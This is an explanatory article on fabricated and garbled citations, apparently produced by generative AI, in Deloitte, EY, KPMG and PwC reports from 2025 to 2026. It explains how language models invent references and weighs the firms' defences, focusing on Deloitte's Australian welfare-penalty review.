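# AI-fabricated sources in reports by Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, 2025–2026

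## The reports, the firms and the terms

Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, known as the Big Four, are the world's largest accounting networks. They audit company accounts and sell consulting to businesses and governments. Between the second half of 2025 and July 2026, outsiders found false references or claims in at least one report from each firm and attributed them, with varying certainty, to generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that writes text on request). Governments had paid for some of the reports, while others were free research meant to attract clients.

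The Next Web's *PwC sells advice on using AI responsibly* (2026), published on 29 July, described PwC as "the fourth Big Four firm caught", after KPMG, EY and Deloitte. The other three cases did come first. Ghani, an accounting manager writing in the magazine of the professional body ACCA, dates Deloitte Australia's refund to October 2025, a second Deloitte case in Canada to November, EY's withdrawal to May 2026 and the KPMG findings to June. The Next Web says EY retracted its study "last month", which would mean June and appears to be a mistake. The errors in Deloitte's Australian report came to light before the refund. Deloitte (2025) explained its use of AI to the Australian department in a letter of 2 September, and a note in the corrected report, quoted by Willison (2025), dates the new version to 26 September.

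PwC was the last of the four firms to be exposed, though it was the first to publish. PwC Middle East released one of its four reports in October 2024, nine months before the date on Deloitte's Australian report. The other three firms after Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, were exposed by GPTZero, which sells AI-detection and citation-checking software. In *Chasing the Hallucinations*, its investigation of EY, GPTZero said it had built an automated pipeline to scan consulting firms' public reports and would release its results one report at a time. The order in which these three firms were exposed is therefore at least partly the order in which GPTZero chose to publish.

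### The firms and what they sell

PwC is a brand that legally separate firms share, and one of them, PwC Middle East, was responsible for the four reports. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* investigation of PwC describes a network of member firms in 136 countries with around 370,000 people. PwC Middle East has 12,000 of those people. Each member firm has its own partners, signs its own contracts and is responsible for its own work, while the network licenses the name and sets common standards.

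The Next Web did not distinguish between member firms. It put the Middle East reports next to an interview with Paul Griggs, the chief executive of PwC in the United States, and concluded, "His own firm just proved him right," although Griggs's firm did not produce those reports. It also wrote that Deloitte had twice slipped AI fabrications into government reports, counting one report by Deloitte's Australian firm and one by its Canadian firm. Still, the firms can't reasonably benefit from a shared name and treat one firm's errors as irrelevant to the others. Clients pay extra for that name, and a member firm that prints the PwC logo on a report relies on the reputation of the whole network.

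KPMG International, the English private company that coordinates KPMG's member firms, published KPMG's report itself. The report also appeared in national versions, which differed mainly in the foreword and contact details, according to GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* investigation of KPMG. Of these reports, KPMG's is the most reasonable to attribute to a network as a whole.

None of the cases concerns an audit, which is an independent opinion on whether an organisation's financial statements are fair. The law requires listed companies to have one, professional standards govern the evidence behind it, and regulators inspect the auditors' files. Consulting has no comparable regime, so the contract and the firm's own reviewers set the standard. In its letter, Deloitte calls the Australian job an "Assurance Review", which can mislead because the phrase comes from the auditing side of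 the business. The job was a review of a government computer system for penalising jobseekers.

In consulting, a client report is one that a named client commissions and pays for. The client can demand corrections or a refund. The Australian federal report cost A$440,000 (Stanciuc, 2026, *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*), and Deloitte agreed to refund part of it. The Canadian one, a health report for Newfoundland and Labrador, cost nearly C$1.6 million (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*).

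A marketing report has no client, so there is no fee to refund. The firms call these reports "thought leadership". International Accounting Bulletin described the PwC papers as a way to help partners win consulting work in the Middle East. When one of these reports is wrong, the firm can correct it or take it down. EY removed its study and, according to Consulting.ca's *EY Canada takes down study after apparent AI hallucinations*, began reviewing why it had published it. KPMG also withdrew its report. PwC Middle East told the Financial Times, as quoted by The Decoder, that it was "updating a limited number of supporting citations".

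Deloitte wrote all the client reports in these cases, and all the marketing reports come from EY, KPMG and PwC. This split probably reflects which reports outsiders can see. Most client reports stay private, though governments often publish the ones they commission, and GPTZero's pipeline covers only public reports.

### The cases in order

Deloitte has since run into two more disputes, in Wellington and in Western Australia, and neither is settled.

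Deloitte's review of staffing at Wellington's city council cost NZ$435,000. When it was released, RNZ (2025) reported that it had concluded the council had 330 too many staff. In a radio interview in September 2026, the mayor, Andrew Little, said that AI had written "large chunks" of the review. Wong (2026) reports in *Mayor* that Little did not say which parts. Council papers list serious errors in the staff figures, but these came from miscounting and old data, and the public evidence does not link them to AI. Deloitte has said that it uses AI tools "where appropriate" and that it is satisfied with the review's conclusions.

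Deloitte stated in its study of a merger of three Perth universities in Western Australia that generative AI had helped it gather research, summarise and proofread. Critics then found references to works that do not exist, and Guardian Australia found wrong cost totals. The dispute is over how serious these problems are. Deloitte at first called the false references minor errors. The state government, which paid A$166,000 and wants the money back quickly, has relayed an assurance that the modelling and findings stand. The evidence that the state has suspended Deloitte from government work, a serious sanction, is thin. Cedar News' *Debacle Reported by Deloitte suspended by WA government after AI* (2026), a one-sentence item of 25 November, reports the suspension but not its terms or length.

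The table puts the Big Four cases in order of exposure, with each fee in its own currency.

| Member firm | Report | Client or audience | Issued | Exposed | Exposed by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte Australia | Review of a jobseeker penalty system (A$440,000) | Australian employment department | 4 July 2025 | By October 2025 | Christopher Rudge, an academic | Corrected version; partial refund |
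| Deloitte Canada | Health report (nearly C$1.6 million) | Newfoundland and Labrador government | 2025 | November 2025 | The Independent, a local news outlet | Amended report |
| EY Canada | *Points of Attack*, on loyalty schemes | Marketing | Late 2025 | May 2026 | GPTZero | EY withdrew it |
| KPMG International | *Total Experience*, on customer service and AI | Marketing | 28 October 2025 | 12 June 2026 | GPTZero; Financial Times verified | KPMG withdrew it |
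| PwC Middle East | Four reports on AI, electric vehicles and public services | Marketing | 2024–2026 | July 2026 | GPTZero; Financial Times verified | PwC said it was updating some citations |
| Deloitte New Zealand | *Future Fit Pōneke*, on council staffing (NZ$435,000) | Wellington City Council | 25 November 2025 | By September 2026 | Council papers; the mayor | Contested: Deloitte stands by its conclusions; role of AI unproven |
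| Deloitte Australia | University merger study (A$166,000) | Western Australian government | By 12 October 2026 | October 2026 | A Reddit post, then Guardian Australia | Contested: state seeks refund; Deloitte to reissue; effect on findings in dispute |

*Watchdog says it can't investigate Deloitte over use of AI* (Brake, 2026) is an August 2026 follow-up on the Canadian case in The Independent, the outlet that had exposed the errors.

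### How language models produce false references

A hallucination is false content that a language model produces as fact. Ghani attributes hallucinations to the models being "probabilistic rather than deterministic", which is only part of the explanation. An engineer can switch off the randomness, so that the same request always yields the same text, and the model will still invent references, because the problem lies in what it computes.

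Developers train a language model on an enormous body of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). They adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts each token well from the tokens before it. The text includes a vast number of reference lists, but the model contains no catalogue of them. The model may be able to reproduce a reference word for word if thousands of papers cite the work, but a work cited by only two papers leaves little in the model beyond a small contribution to the general pattern of what references look like.

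Now suppose that a consultant asks for a paragraph, with sources, on night buses and missed hospital appointments. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Where a reference is due, out comes a surname common in transport research. Given that surname, a plausible co-author follows, then a recent year, a title containing the words of the request, a journal that does print such articles, and a volume number in the right range. For a reference made of tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, the probability of the whole, given the request, is

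P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

Each factor measures how well one piece fits the pieces before it, not whether the work exists. A false reference built from common parts can therefore be more probable than a true reference to an obscure paper, and it will look right because format is the most regular part of a reference. GPTZero found an example in one of the PwC Middle East reports, which cited an article on electric vehicles and air quality in Riyadh, with three authors, a genuine journal, page numbers and a digital identifier. GPTZero could find no trace of the article.

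Many current tools search the web before they answer, so the web addresses they cite are now usually genuine. The tool turns the request into search queries, a search engine returns real pages, and the software pastes extracts from them into the model's prompt. But the model still writes by prediction, and it may have only a fragment of each page to work from. It can merge two sources, invent a detail that the request called for but the page lacked, attach a link to the wrong sentence, or reword a title that it should have copied.

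GPTZero suspects that something like this happened at KPMG. It thinks someone asked a research tool for examples of companies using "agentic AI" (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), and the tool produced them whether or not the sources contained any. One case study turned a press release about an energy company's investment in a start-up into a description of a household service run by AI agents. GPTZero inferred how this happened from the finished report. *Incident 1563* (2026), the KPMG entry in the AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, does not confirm which system was involved or to what extent.

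Direct traces of AI use are rare. One link in a PwC Middle East report contained the tag "utm_source=chatgpt.com", which ChatGPT adds to links in its answers. The tag is good evidence that somebody reached the page through ChatGPT, but it does not show who or what wrote the sentence citing that page. A search can also turn up sources that other people made up. For example, GPTZero traced a non-existent McKinsey report cited in EY's study to an earlier blog post.

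### Three kinds of error

Critics and journalists tend to call all of these errors hallucinations or fake footnotes. It is worth keeping them apart, and the night buses will serve again. Imagine an article of 2019 by Marsh and Okafor, "Night buses and missed hospital appointments", which found that missed appointments fell by 4% in one town after a night bus began running. (The article and its authors are made up for this purpose.)

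A fabricated source is a cited work that does not exist. For example, a consultant's report might cite Okafor (2021), "The hospital dividend of rural transport", when nobody has written a paper with that title.

A garbled reference points to a real work but gets its details wrong. The report cites "Marsh, Okafor and Lindqvist (2020), *How night buses cut missed appointments*". This citation has an extra author, the wrong year and a reworded title, but a patient reader can still identify the article.

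An unsupported claim is one attributed to a real source that does not contain it. For example, the report gives a correct citation for Marsh and Okafor's article but uses it to support the claim that night buses cut missed appointments by 40% across the country, which the article does not say. Software that only checks whether a cited work exists will miss this error, so someone has to read the article.

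GPTZero's term "vibe citation" spans these categories. It covers any citation with errors typical of AI and rare in human writing, from a reworded title to a wholly invented work, but excludes spelling mistakes and dead links. A count of vibe citations can therefore include real sources cited wrongly as well as fabricated ones. Of the 45 citations in KPMG's report, GPTZero judged five accurate and 12 too vague or flawed to match to any source. The other 28 were garbled references, with paraphrased titles or false details attached to a real source.

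The PwC reports show how much the wording matters. The Next Web called them "stuffed with fake footnotes and made-up sources", but GPTZero, which had a commercial interest in finding more, counted four vibe citations across all four reports. Most of the other faults it documented were unsupported claims, which may well be worse because a reader who follows the footnote finds a real page and is likely to stop checking.

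The double-counted posts in Wellington and the wrong totals in Western Australia are data and arithmetic errors, and fit none of the three categories. Consultants were making such errors long before they had language models.

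## Four explanations of the errors

People who agree on the errors in these reports disagree about how they got there and how much they matter. The firms usually reply that a few references were wrong but the analysis is sound. Critics say that staff passed on AI output without checking it. Sceptics doubt that bad references prove that AI was used. Other commentators blame the business of publishing so many reports so quickly, rather than individual authors.

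### A limited number of wrong references

PwC Middle East gave the firms' usual explanation, that the errors did not affect the substance, for its marketing reports, and Deloitte gave it for its advice to governments. Deloitte's client, the Australian employment department, also said that the substance of the firm's review remained and that the recommendations had not changed, as Tadros and Karp reported in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (2025).

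The best argument for this view is the timing of the AI use. In a letter of 2 September 2025, published in the Department of Finance's freedom-of-information release *FOI 25-26/084* (2025), Deloitte said its team had used generative AI on the citations at the end of the job. Staff gave the software their complete list of sources and draft citations, and asked it to complete the citations according to a style guide. If the software introduced the errors into the references at that point, the team had already done its analysis.

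The board of NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, made a similar argument after GPTZero found citations that it attributed to AI error in at least 53 accepted papers. The board suggested that the content of the papers was not necessarily invalid, because an author might have given a language model a partial description of a real work and asked for a formatted reference (Goldman, *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, 2026). In *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, the computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis quotes a colleague who goes further, calling such references "very much typos".

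If the firms are right, each false reference has a real source behind it that supports the same sentence, and a correction just swaps one for the other. The most damaging discovery would be a main finding that no real source supports. Christopher Rudge, the academic who exposed the Australian report, thinks the corrected version suggests that the original claims had no clear basis in evidence. He says in HRD's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse* that Deloitte replaced single false references with as many as eight new ones. This is suggestive but not conclusive, since an embarrassed author might well add extra references for safety.

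The comparison with typos also has a drawback. If a reference can be false without affecting the argument, the argument didn't need it. Spinellis accepts this. He thinks that many academic citations are perfunctory and served mainly to show effort, and that AI now lets authors produce them with almost none. He wants journals to demand fewer citations. A consulting firm can hardly tell a client that its citations are perfunctory, because the client takes a page of footnotes as a sign of the research it paid for.

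### Output that nobody checked properly

Critics say that clients paid for judgment that nobody exercised. Paul Esau, who wrote GPTZero's investigation of KPMG, suspected that no human at the firm had double-checked its citations, claims or sources, according to City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*. The Australian senator Deborah O'Neill said that Deloitte had "a human intelligence problem". Shaun Cremins, an independent consultant, told the business magazine Raconteur that a client who pays Big Four rates for unverified AI content should ask, "what exactly are you paying for?"

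Deloitte had used a language model, with the department's consent, to analyse the computer code under review, but the first version of the report did not disclose this. Rudge told Tadros and Karp that nobody could trust the recommendations because AI had done the core analysis. That goes too far, because a language model may read code correctly. The false footnotes are a reason to check the analysis again, but they don't prove that it failed.

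If the critics are right, the errors should be ones that any reader could have found by opening the source or comparing two pages of the same report, and many were. Ghani argues that simply comparing the figures would have exposed the contradictory totals in EY's study, and that checking sources by hand would have caught the false citations in the Deloitte and KPMG reports.

The strongest evidence against the critics would show that competent people checked the work thoroughly and still missed the errors. Deloitte has offered a little evidence of this, telling the Department of Finance that staff had reviewed the AI output and corrected some errors but had not found them all. If so, "nobody checked" is literally false in at least that case. Ghani thinks it almost impossible that any of these reports went out with no review, and more likely that the review was too weak. He writes that firms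 designed their reviews to catch human mistakes such as misjudgment and miscalculation, and that reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to assume that computer output is accurate.

A sincere review might also fail because a reviewer short of time looks hardest where a draft looks weak, such as at a clumsy paragraph or a half-finished note. Farrell argues in *Your firm's review process runs on a signal AI doesn't send* (2026) that AI output looks excellent everywhere, so the places that need scrutiny are harder to find. But this is a better excuse for missing a flaw in an argument than for missing a fabricated reference, because a reviewer can open every reference. KPMG's report had 45, which would take less than four hours to check at five minutes each.

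Most of the accountants and professional bodies that have commented agree with the critics about responsibility. Nikki MacKenzie, who teaches accounting at Georgia Tech, told CFO Dive, a news site for finance executives, that accountants "have to own the work". Kat Hearn's *Using AI with confidence* (2026), guidance from the English chartered accountants' institute ICAEW, tells members never to treat AI as an authoritative source and to be as sceptical of it as of any other information. Gaetano reports in *False info, real problems* (2026) that accountants tend to see controlling hallucinations as a matter of governance first and technology second. The law firm Kingsley Napley saw the Deloitte cases as a warning to British accountants as new technology provisions in ICAEW's ethics code took effect (*When AI gets it wrong*, 2025).

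Tamzen Isaacson of the Management Consultancies Association, a trade body to which all of the Big Four belong, told Raconteur that consultants now routinely use AI for research and drafting. She said they combine it with human expertise to make sure the results are accurate. That may be true of most projects, but the critics are complaining about the cases in which it did not happen.

### Bad references without AI

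Sceptics point out that people cited nonexistent works long before ChatGPT. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, calls these "ghost references" in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*. He says people can create them by making a typing error, copying another author's reference list, confusing two similar papers or misremembering a title. One ghost reference had 43 citations on Google Scholar, and some of the citing papers were dated 2019 and 2021. Tay cautions that these were poor-quality papers whose dates may be wrong. He also cites research from 2003 which estimated that only about a fifth of people who cite a paper have read it.

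Ghosts can also spread through copying. When Google Scholar cannot match a reference to a document, it may create an entry for the missing work. Other authors see the entry, assume the work exists and cite it. An AI tool that searches the web can then make the same mistake and pass on a false reference that a person may have created. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the ghost with 43 citations, it treated a page that only cited the work as proof that the work existed.

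The literary scholar Martin Paul Eve blames people in *On citations, AI, and not reading* (2025). He sees the core problem as authors citing what they have not read, under pressure to publish and in a system that treats footnotes as symbols of scholarship. The Decoder raised a similar doubt about PwC's reports, calling it "a separate question" whether the errors were really an AI problem, but did not pursue it.

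If the sceptics are right about the consultancies, reports that the same firms published before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 should contain false references at a similar rate. A clean record before that date and a sharp rise after it would be strong evidence against the sceptics. False references in biomedical papers rose twelvefold between 2023 and early 2026, according to a study that Raconteur cites, but a rise across thousands of papers doesn't show what caused any one faulty reference. The sceptics' case is strongest for garbled references and unsupported claims, which careless people have always produced.

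Tay says that generative AI speeds the problem up. Neither his explanation nor Eve's does much to excuse the firms, because a consultant who copied a ghost reference from someone else's list did not read the source either. Authors who have plainly submitted unchecked AI text to the preprint server arXiv now face a one-year ban, and Tay notes that a hallucinated reference counts as evidence against them. The NeurIPS board, by contrast, saw such references as possible formatting slips.

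### The price of checking

The commercial explanation starts with the number of reports firms publish. Big consultancies have put out hundreds of "thought leadership" pieces on AI in the past few years to attract clients, according to the Financial Times' *KPMG report contained AI hallucinations on benefits of . . . AI*. The Next Web says they have also pushed their own staff to use AI to work faster. The Irish Times column *KPMG the latest firm to be caught out using AI* (2026) argues that AI can compile a 30-page report in minutes, so firms can publish more and earn more, but checking the facts still takes time and money.

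Marek Kowalkiewicz, a professor at QUT Business School in Australia, writes in the Institute of Financial Accountants article *Avoiding your own Deloitte AI moment* (2025) that professionals used to spend about 80% of their time creating a piece of work and 20% checking it. With AI, many teams now spend less time creating the work and the same amount of time checking it. Suppose a report once took 100 hours. If AI reduces the drafting from 80 hours to 20 and the team still checks for 20, the report takes 40 hours. Kowalkiewicz recommends 20 hours of drafting and 80 of checking and refining, which brings the total back to 100 with, as he admits, "seemingly no efficiency gain". This is good advice, but a firm that adopted AI to save time has little reason to follow it.

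The incentive is weakest for a free report. A firm that thinks only of money will check its work when

p × L > C

where p is the chance that someone exposes the errors, L is the loss that would follow and C is the cost of checking. With no fee to refund, L is mostly embarrassment. Until GPTZero began scanning reports automatically, p was probably small too. MacKenzie told CFO Dive after the first Deloitte case that firms would come to see such errors as "a normal cost of doing business". Checking may also lose the people who do it. ICAEW has described new pressure on accountants to cut junior roles as generative AI spreads (*Are businesses expecting too much of AI?*, 2026), and tracing footnotes is often a junior's job.

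On this account, marketing reports should be worse than client reports, and their errors should favour whatever the firm is selling. KPMG's report fits the second prediction, since its false case studies exaggerated how far businesses had adopted AI. PwC was also marketing its AI expertise when its faulty reports came to light, according to The Irish Times' *PwC published ‘thought leadership’ reports marred by AI hallucinations* (2026). But a language model tends to supply success stories when asked for them, whatever the firm's motives.

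The commercial explanation fits Deloitte's errors poorly. They were in reports that governments had commissioned, where the firm had a fee and a client to lose, so the rush to publish free marketing cannot explain every case. The explanation also rests largely on inference, because its proponents cite the firms' incentives but no budget or instruction that cut the checking of a particular report.

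### Which explanations can be true together

The critics' view and the commercial explanation are compatible, but they lead to different remedies. Critics describe what staff failed to do, and commercial pressure may be why they failed. Tadros (2025) reports that Deloitte decided to discipline staff who had not vetted the AI material. That makes sense if they ignored the rules, but if the schedule left them no time to follow the rules, discipline punishes the wrong people. Staff probably knew the rules, because Deloitte says it had trained everyone on the team to review AI output against the source material.

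The firms' claim that the damage was confined to formatting can conflict with the sceptics' claim that nobody has shown AI to be responsible. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that its investigation had confirmed that generative AI tools produced the faulty citations. This supports the first claim, but a firm that admits it can't also make the second. If a firm denies that AI was the cause, it has to explain how else works that do not exist got into its report. The obvious explanation is that its consultants cited things they had not read, which is worse for the analysis than a formatting fault.

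Deloitte seems to have given both accounts. A month after the letter, an unnamed source told Tadros and Karp that the firm's internal review had linked the problems to human error and had reached no conclusion on whether staff had used AI incorrectly. Both accounts may be true if "human error" means that people missed the software's mistakes. PwC promised to update its citations but did not explain how the errors got in.

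### Where they part

Seven disagreements remain, and the evidence on each differs from case to case.

- Did the conclusions survive? That depends on whether each finding has support apart from the false sources, which a corrected reference list does not show by itself.
- Can clients rely on what firms say about their use of AI? After Deloitte reissued its report in October 2025, EY, KPMG and PwC stressed how strictly they vet AI output, according to Tadros. KPMG published its faulty report on the 28th of that month. Kowalkiewicz wants firms to tell clients why they used AI, which tools they used and where, and to let clients refuse.
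- Does a free report do harm? EY stressed that its study was not connected to work for any client. GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, told the Financial Times that such reports "poison the well of information", because readers trust the big firms and repeat what they publish.
- Were the errors in the references or in the facts? The bank UBS called KPMG's description of its AI agents "factually incorrect", and no change to a footnote can repair that.
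- Was AI the cause? Deloitte's admission settles this for the citations in its Australian report. GPTZero had to infer it for EY, KPMG and PwC.
- How common is the problem? Jack Castonguay, an accounting professor at Hofstra University, told CFO Dive that he was surprised it had taken so long to happen at a major firm. The known cases, however, are only the ones that somebody examined.
- What does the firm owe? Anyone who regards the errors as typos will be content with a corrected version. O'Neill, who thinks the client did not get the expertise it paid for, said that a partial refund "looks like a partial apology".

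## Whether false sources undermined Deloitte's advice to governments in 2025

Deloitte defended both its Australian and Canadian reports of 2025 by saying that some references were wrong but the findings were unaffected. Outsiders can check this for the Australian report because two government departments have released Deloitte's letters and officials' notes on each footnote. The Australian report's main finding remains sound, but the sources Deloitte first cited do not support some of the Canadian report's claims about cost.

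### What Australia asked Deloitte to test

Australia pays income support to unemployed people on condition that they look for work, attend appointments and take part in training. Since July 2018 a mostly automated system, the Targeted Compliance Framework, has penalised people who miss these obligations. According to the corrected version of Deloitte's final report, *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), a person who misses an obligation without a valid reason gets a demerit point, and five demerits in six months can move them into a penalty zone. There, the first failure costs them one week's payment and the second costs two weeks' payment. After a third, the payment stops and they must wait four weeks and apply again. About 640,000 people were subject to these obligations in each month of late 2024.

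The department had reason to worry about automation. Under an earlier scheme, Robodebt, the government had used averaged tax records to calculate debts that many welfare recipients did not owe. After Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court, the government agreed in 2019 to orders accepting that averaged records alone could not establish a debt. By 2024 the department had also found three defects in the newer penalty system. Together they had harmed at least 1,326 people, and two had gone unnoticed for five years.

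In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte for A$440,000 to check whether the system's rules and software followed the law and government policy. It also asked Deloitte to identify urgent risks, compare the software with other large public systems and assess the department's own oversight. Deloitte delivered a short Statement of Assurance on 18 June 2025 and the final report on 4 July. Deloitte said it could not assure the department that the system reliably did what the law required, and it rated the rules, the software and the oversight "not effective".

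### How the errors came to light

Officials looked at the footnotes before the report was final. Papers released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) show that on 1 July an official emailed Deloitte a list of formatting faults, including broken links in 11 footnotes. A stray space had broken most of these links. The check missed the works that later proved to be false because they had no links.

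Christopher Rudge, who studies welfare at the University of Sydney, read the report in early August. He noticed a book credited to Lisa Burton Crawford, a professor of public and constitutional law at the same university, whose title seemed outside her field. In an Associated Press story carried by Newsday, he said it was "either hallucinated by AI or the world's best kept secret". He told Graell (2025), in *Deloitte returns thousands of dollars to the Australian government*, that he had knocked on colleagues' doors to ask whether they had written the works Deloitte attributed to them.

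On 22 August a journalist from the Australian Financial Review asked Deloitte and the department about four of the references. By then, Crawford had confirmed that the two books credited to her did not exist. Deloitte offered replacements for all four references the same day and later corrected others. The table gives five examples.

| Reference in the July report | What was wrong | What Deloitte put in its place |
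|---|---|---|
| Crawford, *The Rule of Law and Administrative Justice in the Welfare State* (2021), cited six times | No such book | A chapter by Crawford and two colleagues, "Laws for Machines and Machine-made Laws" (2021) |
| Crawford, *The Rule of Law and Administrative Discretion* (2021) | No such book | *Interpreting Executive Power* (2020), which Crawford co-edited |
| Carolyn Adams, "Choice, Responsibility and the Regulation of Behaviour" (2012) | No such article | Adams's 2014 article on the office of the Australian Information Commissioner, plus an article by two other authors |
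| Terry Carney, "Automating Compliance and Administrative Justice in Australia's Welfare State" (2024) | Wrong title for a real article | Carney, "Automation and conditionality" (2024) |
| A 2014 speech by "Justice Natalie Cujes Perry" | Wrong first name, title and venue | Justice Melissa Perry's speech "iDecide", given on the same day |

Five days later the newspaper asked about a court judgment. In a summary of Amato's case, Deloitte had quoted "Justice Davis" as saying that "the burden rests on the decision-maker" to be satisfied that a debt is owed. The judge's name is Davies, and the quotation does not appear in the court's orders, which do not contain the two paragraphs Deloitte cited for it. Deloitte also gave the case the reference number of an unrelated migration case.

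Officials then checked each footnote and found that more than a dozen of the works cited in the final report could not be traced, including an article on planning software releases credited to the engineer Björn Regnell. They also found that Deloitte had cited nonexistent sections, 42UC to 42UO, of the Social Security (Administration) Act. This is more embarrassing than a misnamed book because Deloitte was testing the system against that Act.

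Counts of the errors vary. Rudge found up to 20. Shmatko, Esau and Cui ran the report through GPTZero's citation checker, found problems with more than 30 of its 141 citations and classed 19 as hallucinations. A book cited six times can count as one error or six. Some of the works that officials could not find turned out to be real but cited under the wrong name.

### Deloitte's changing account

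Deloitte first said that it had got some titles wrong. On 22 August it drafted a press statement saying, "The content of each article referenced is accurate." Three of the four works did not exist. Deloitte asked the department to approve the draft, but an official declined. In a letter that evening, Deloitte assured the department that the errors were confined to the footnotes and the reference list. The false quotation from the Amato case disproved this within a week, because it was in the body of the report.

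Deloitte gave a different explanation to the Department of Finance, which oversees government contracts. In its letter of 2 September, Deloitte said that staff had used the AI tools ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's own system, which runs on OpenAI's models, at the end of the job. Staff had used them to complete the citations and to shorten a summary of the Amato case that someone had already written. Deloitte added that it had told the employment department the "nature and cause" of the errors.

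Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, disputed this. In a letter of 8 September, which the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) has also released, she wrote that Deloitte had apologised for poorly transcribed references but had never attributed them to AI. She asked the firm to correct the record. Deloitte later accepted that it had not told the department about the AI at first, according to *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), Media Dragon's copy of an Australian Financial Review story.

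The firm also changed its account of how it had checked its work. In the September letter, it said that staff had reviewed the AI output in line with their training and the firm's policies but had missed some errors. In an apology dated 14 October, its Australian chief executive, Joanne Gorton, accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). The second account is more believable because it came from the chief executive, was less flattering to the firm, and came after Deloitte had completed an internal review under its chief risk officer.

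Some of the errors fit well with the claim that AI only garbled the formatting. The reference to "Natalie Cujes Perry" gives Melissa Perry's correct surname and the exact date of her speech. The citation of Carney's article gives the correct journal, year, volume and issue. Software could easily produce either error while completing a half-written citation.

Crawford's non-existent book is harder to explain this way. Deloitte's six citations gave six different page ranges, all between pages 45 and 125, but the chapter Deloitte named as the correct source begins on page 232. So either the software invented every page range or the team had not been using that chapter. The source of Crawford's other supposed book is just as doubtful. The official who checked it thought Deloitte meant *The Rule of Law and the Australian Constitution*, which she published in 2017, while Deloitte said it meant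 the 2020 collection. If a false reference is a garbled version of a real one, the people who wrote it ought to be able to say which, but here the answer was unclear.

Two web references in the July report also contained odd strings such as "dewr.gov.au+2", which resemble the labels ChatGPT attaches to web pages it has found. If they are ChatGPT labels, somebody may have used it to look for sources, not only to format a finished list. The evidence is slight, since ChatGPT might also have searched the web while completing a citation.

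### The correction and the refund

Deloitte sent the department corrected versions of both documents on 26 September. The shorter one, *Statement of Assurance* (2025), had cited Crawford's non-existent book in its second footnote. In the final report Deloitte corrected the references, rewrote the summary of the Amato case and edited the prose. It also disclosed that it had used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that the department licensed and hosted, to help assess whether the system's code matched its requirements.

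That disclosure can mislead, because it covers a use of AI that Deloitte had not blamed for the false citations. Deloitte had blamed MyAssist and ChatGPT, but neither the note explaining the update nor the description of Deloitte's methods mentions them. A reader of the corrected report would learn that Deloitte had used AI, but not that AI had caused the errors.

The department disclosed little more about the changes. Its web page for the report, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), at first described the update as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes", which left out the rewritten account of a court case. The corrections were also incomplete. According to the department's current page, a further corrected version replaced the September one on 3 February 2026. Small errors remain, such as dating the proceedings of a 2021 conference to 2001.

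Rishniw's letter of 8 September also set the size of the refund. She asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment, A$97,587.11 including tax, because the payment had depended on a final report of professional quality and because Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. The Department of Finance disclosed the refund at a Senate hearing on 8 October, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). The refund was about 22% of the fee, but this figure does not indicate how much of the advice the errors had spoiled, because the amount was that of the last instalment.

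The matter was still open in December, when employment officials told the Senate that they could seek more money from Deloitte if the Department of Finance found that the firm had broken the government's code of conduct for suppliers. By then, the partner responsible for the report was leaving the firm, according to Media Dragon.

### Tracing the Australian findings

Deloitte's central finding was that the department usually could not trace an automated penalty back through the software to a written rule, and from that rule to the law that permits it. Deloitte called this lack of traceability the most significant root cause of the system's problems.

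The best evidence for this was a test of the system's business rules, the written instructions the software is supposed to carry out. Deloitte compared 368 of them with the code and with the law and policy behind them. It judged that 83 rules, or 23%, were fully met, meaning they had a clear legal or policy basis and worked in the code as specified. Another 192 were partly met, 62 were not met, and for the remaining 31 it found no evidence either way. In interviews with Deloitte, officials confirmed that nobody kept a register linking the law to the rules.

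None of this depends on Crawford's non-existent book. The book appeared in the July report's chapter on traceability, but the corrected chapter uses academic literature mainly to explain why traceability matters, for example in protecting people's rights. If Deloitte had deleted the book without replacing it, there would still be 83 rules. Nor does Deloitte's point depend on the false quotation from the Amato case. The court's real orders record that the official who raised the debt had no evidence capable of supporting it, which supports the point at least as well as the invented words did.

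Deloitte's method gives better reason than the footnotes to question the finding and to share Rudge's distrust of the AI analysis. Deloitte admits that its mapping of the rules was partly subjective, and asks readers to treat the numbers as qualitative. It describes the mapping as manual, but it also used GPT-4o to assess how well the code matched the requirements, and it does not explain how far the model's output shaped the results. While discussing the output of both the code-analysis tool and MyAssist, Deloitte told the Department of Finance that its reviewers had missed some errors, but it did not say which tool the errors came from.

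The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, examined the same system in a separate report, *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, subtitled "when the law is changed but the system isn't". The Ombudsman found that the system had unlawfully cancelled at least 964 payments between April 2022 and July 2024, according to the Brotherhood of St. Laurence's *Urgent employment services reform needed to address compliance failings* (2025). One would expect such failures if nobody could trace the software back to the law. They make Deloitte's general finding much easier to believe, though they don't confirm its count of 83 rules.

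Some of Deloitte's smaller claims did rest on false sources. Footnote 14 of the July report cited only Adams's non-existent article. In the corrected report, the same footnote supports a statement that modern regulation is normally flexible, proportionate and fair, particularly in complex cases. It now cites six works, including Adams's article on the information commissioner's office, which seems a poor match for a claim about welfare penalties. The statement is probably true, and one of the six works is a standard book on regulation that Deloitte had already cited elsewhere, but Deloitte found proper support for the claim only after making it.

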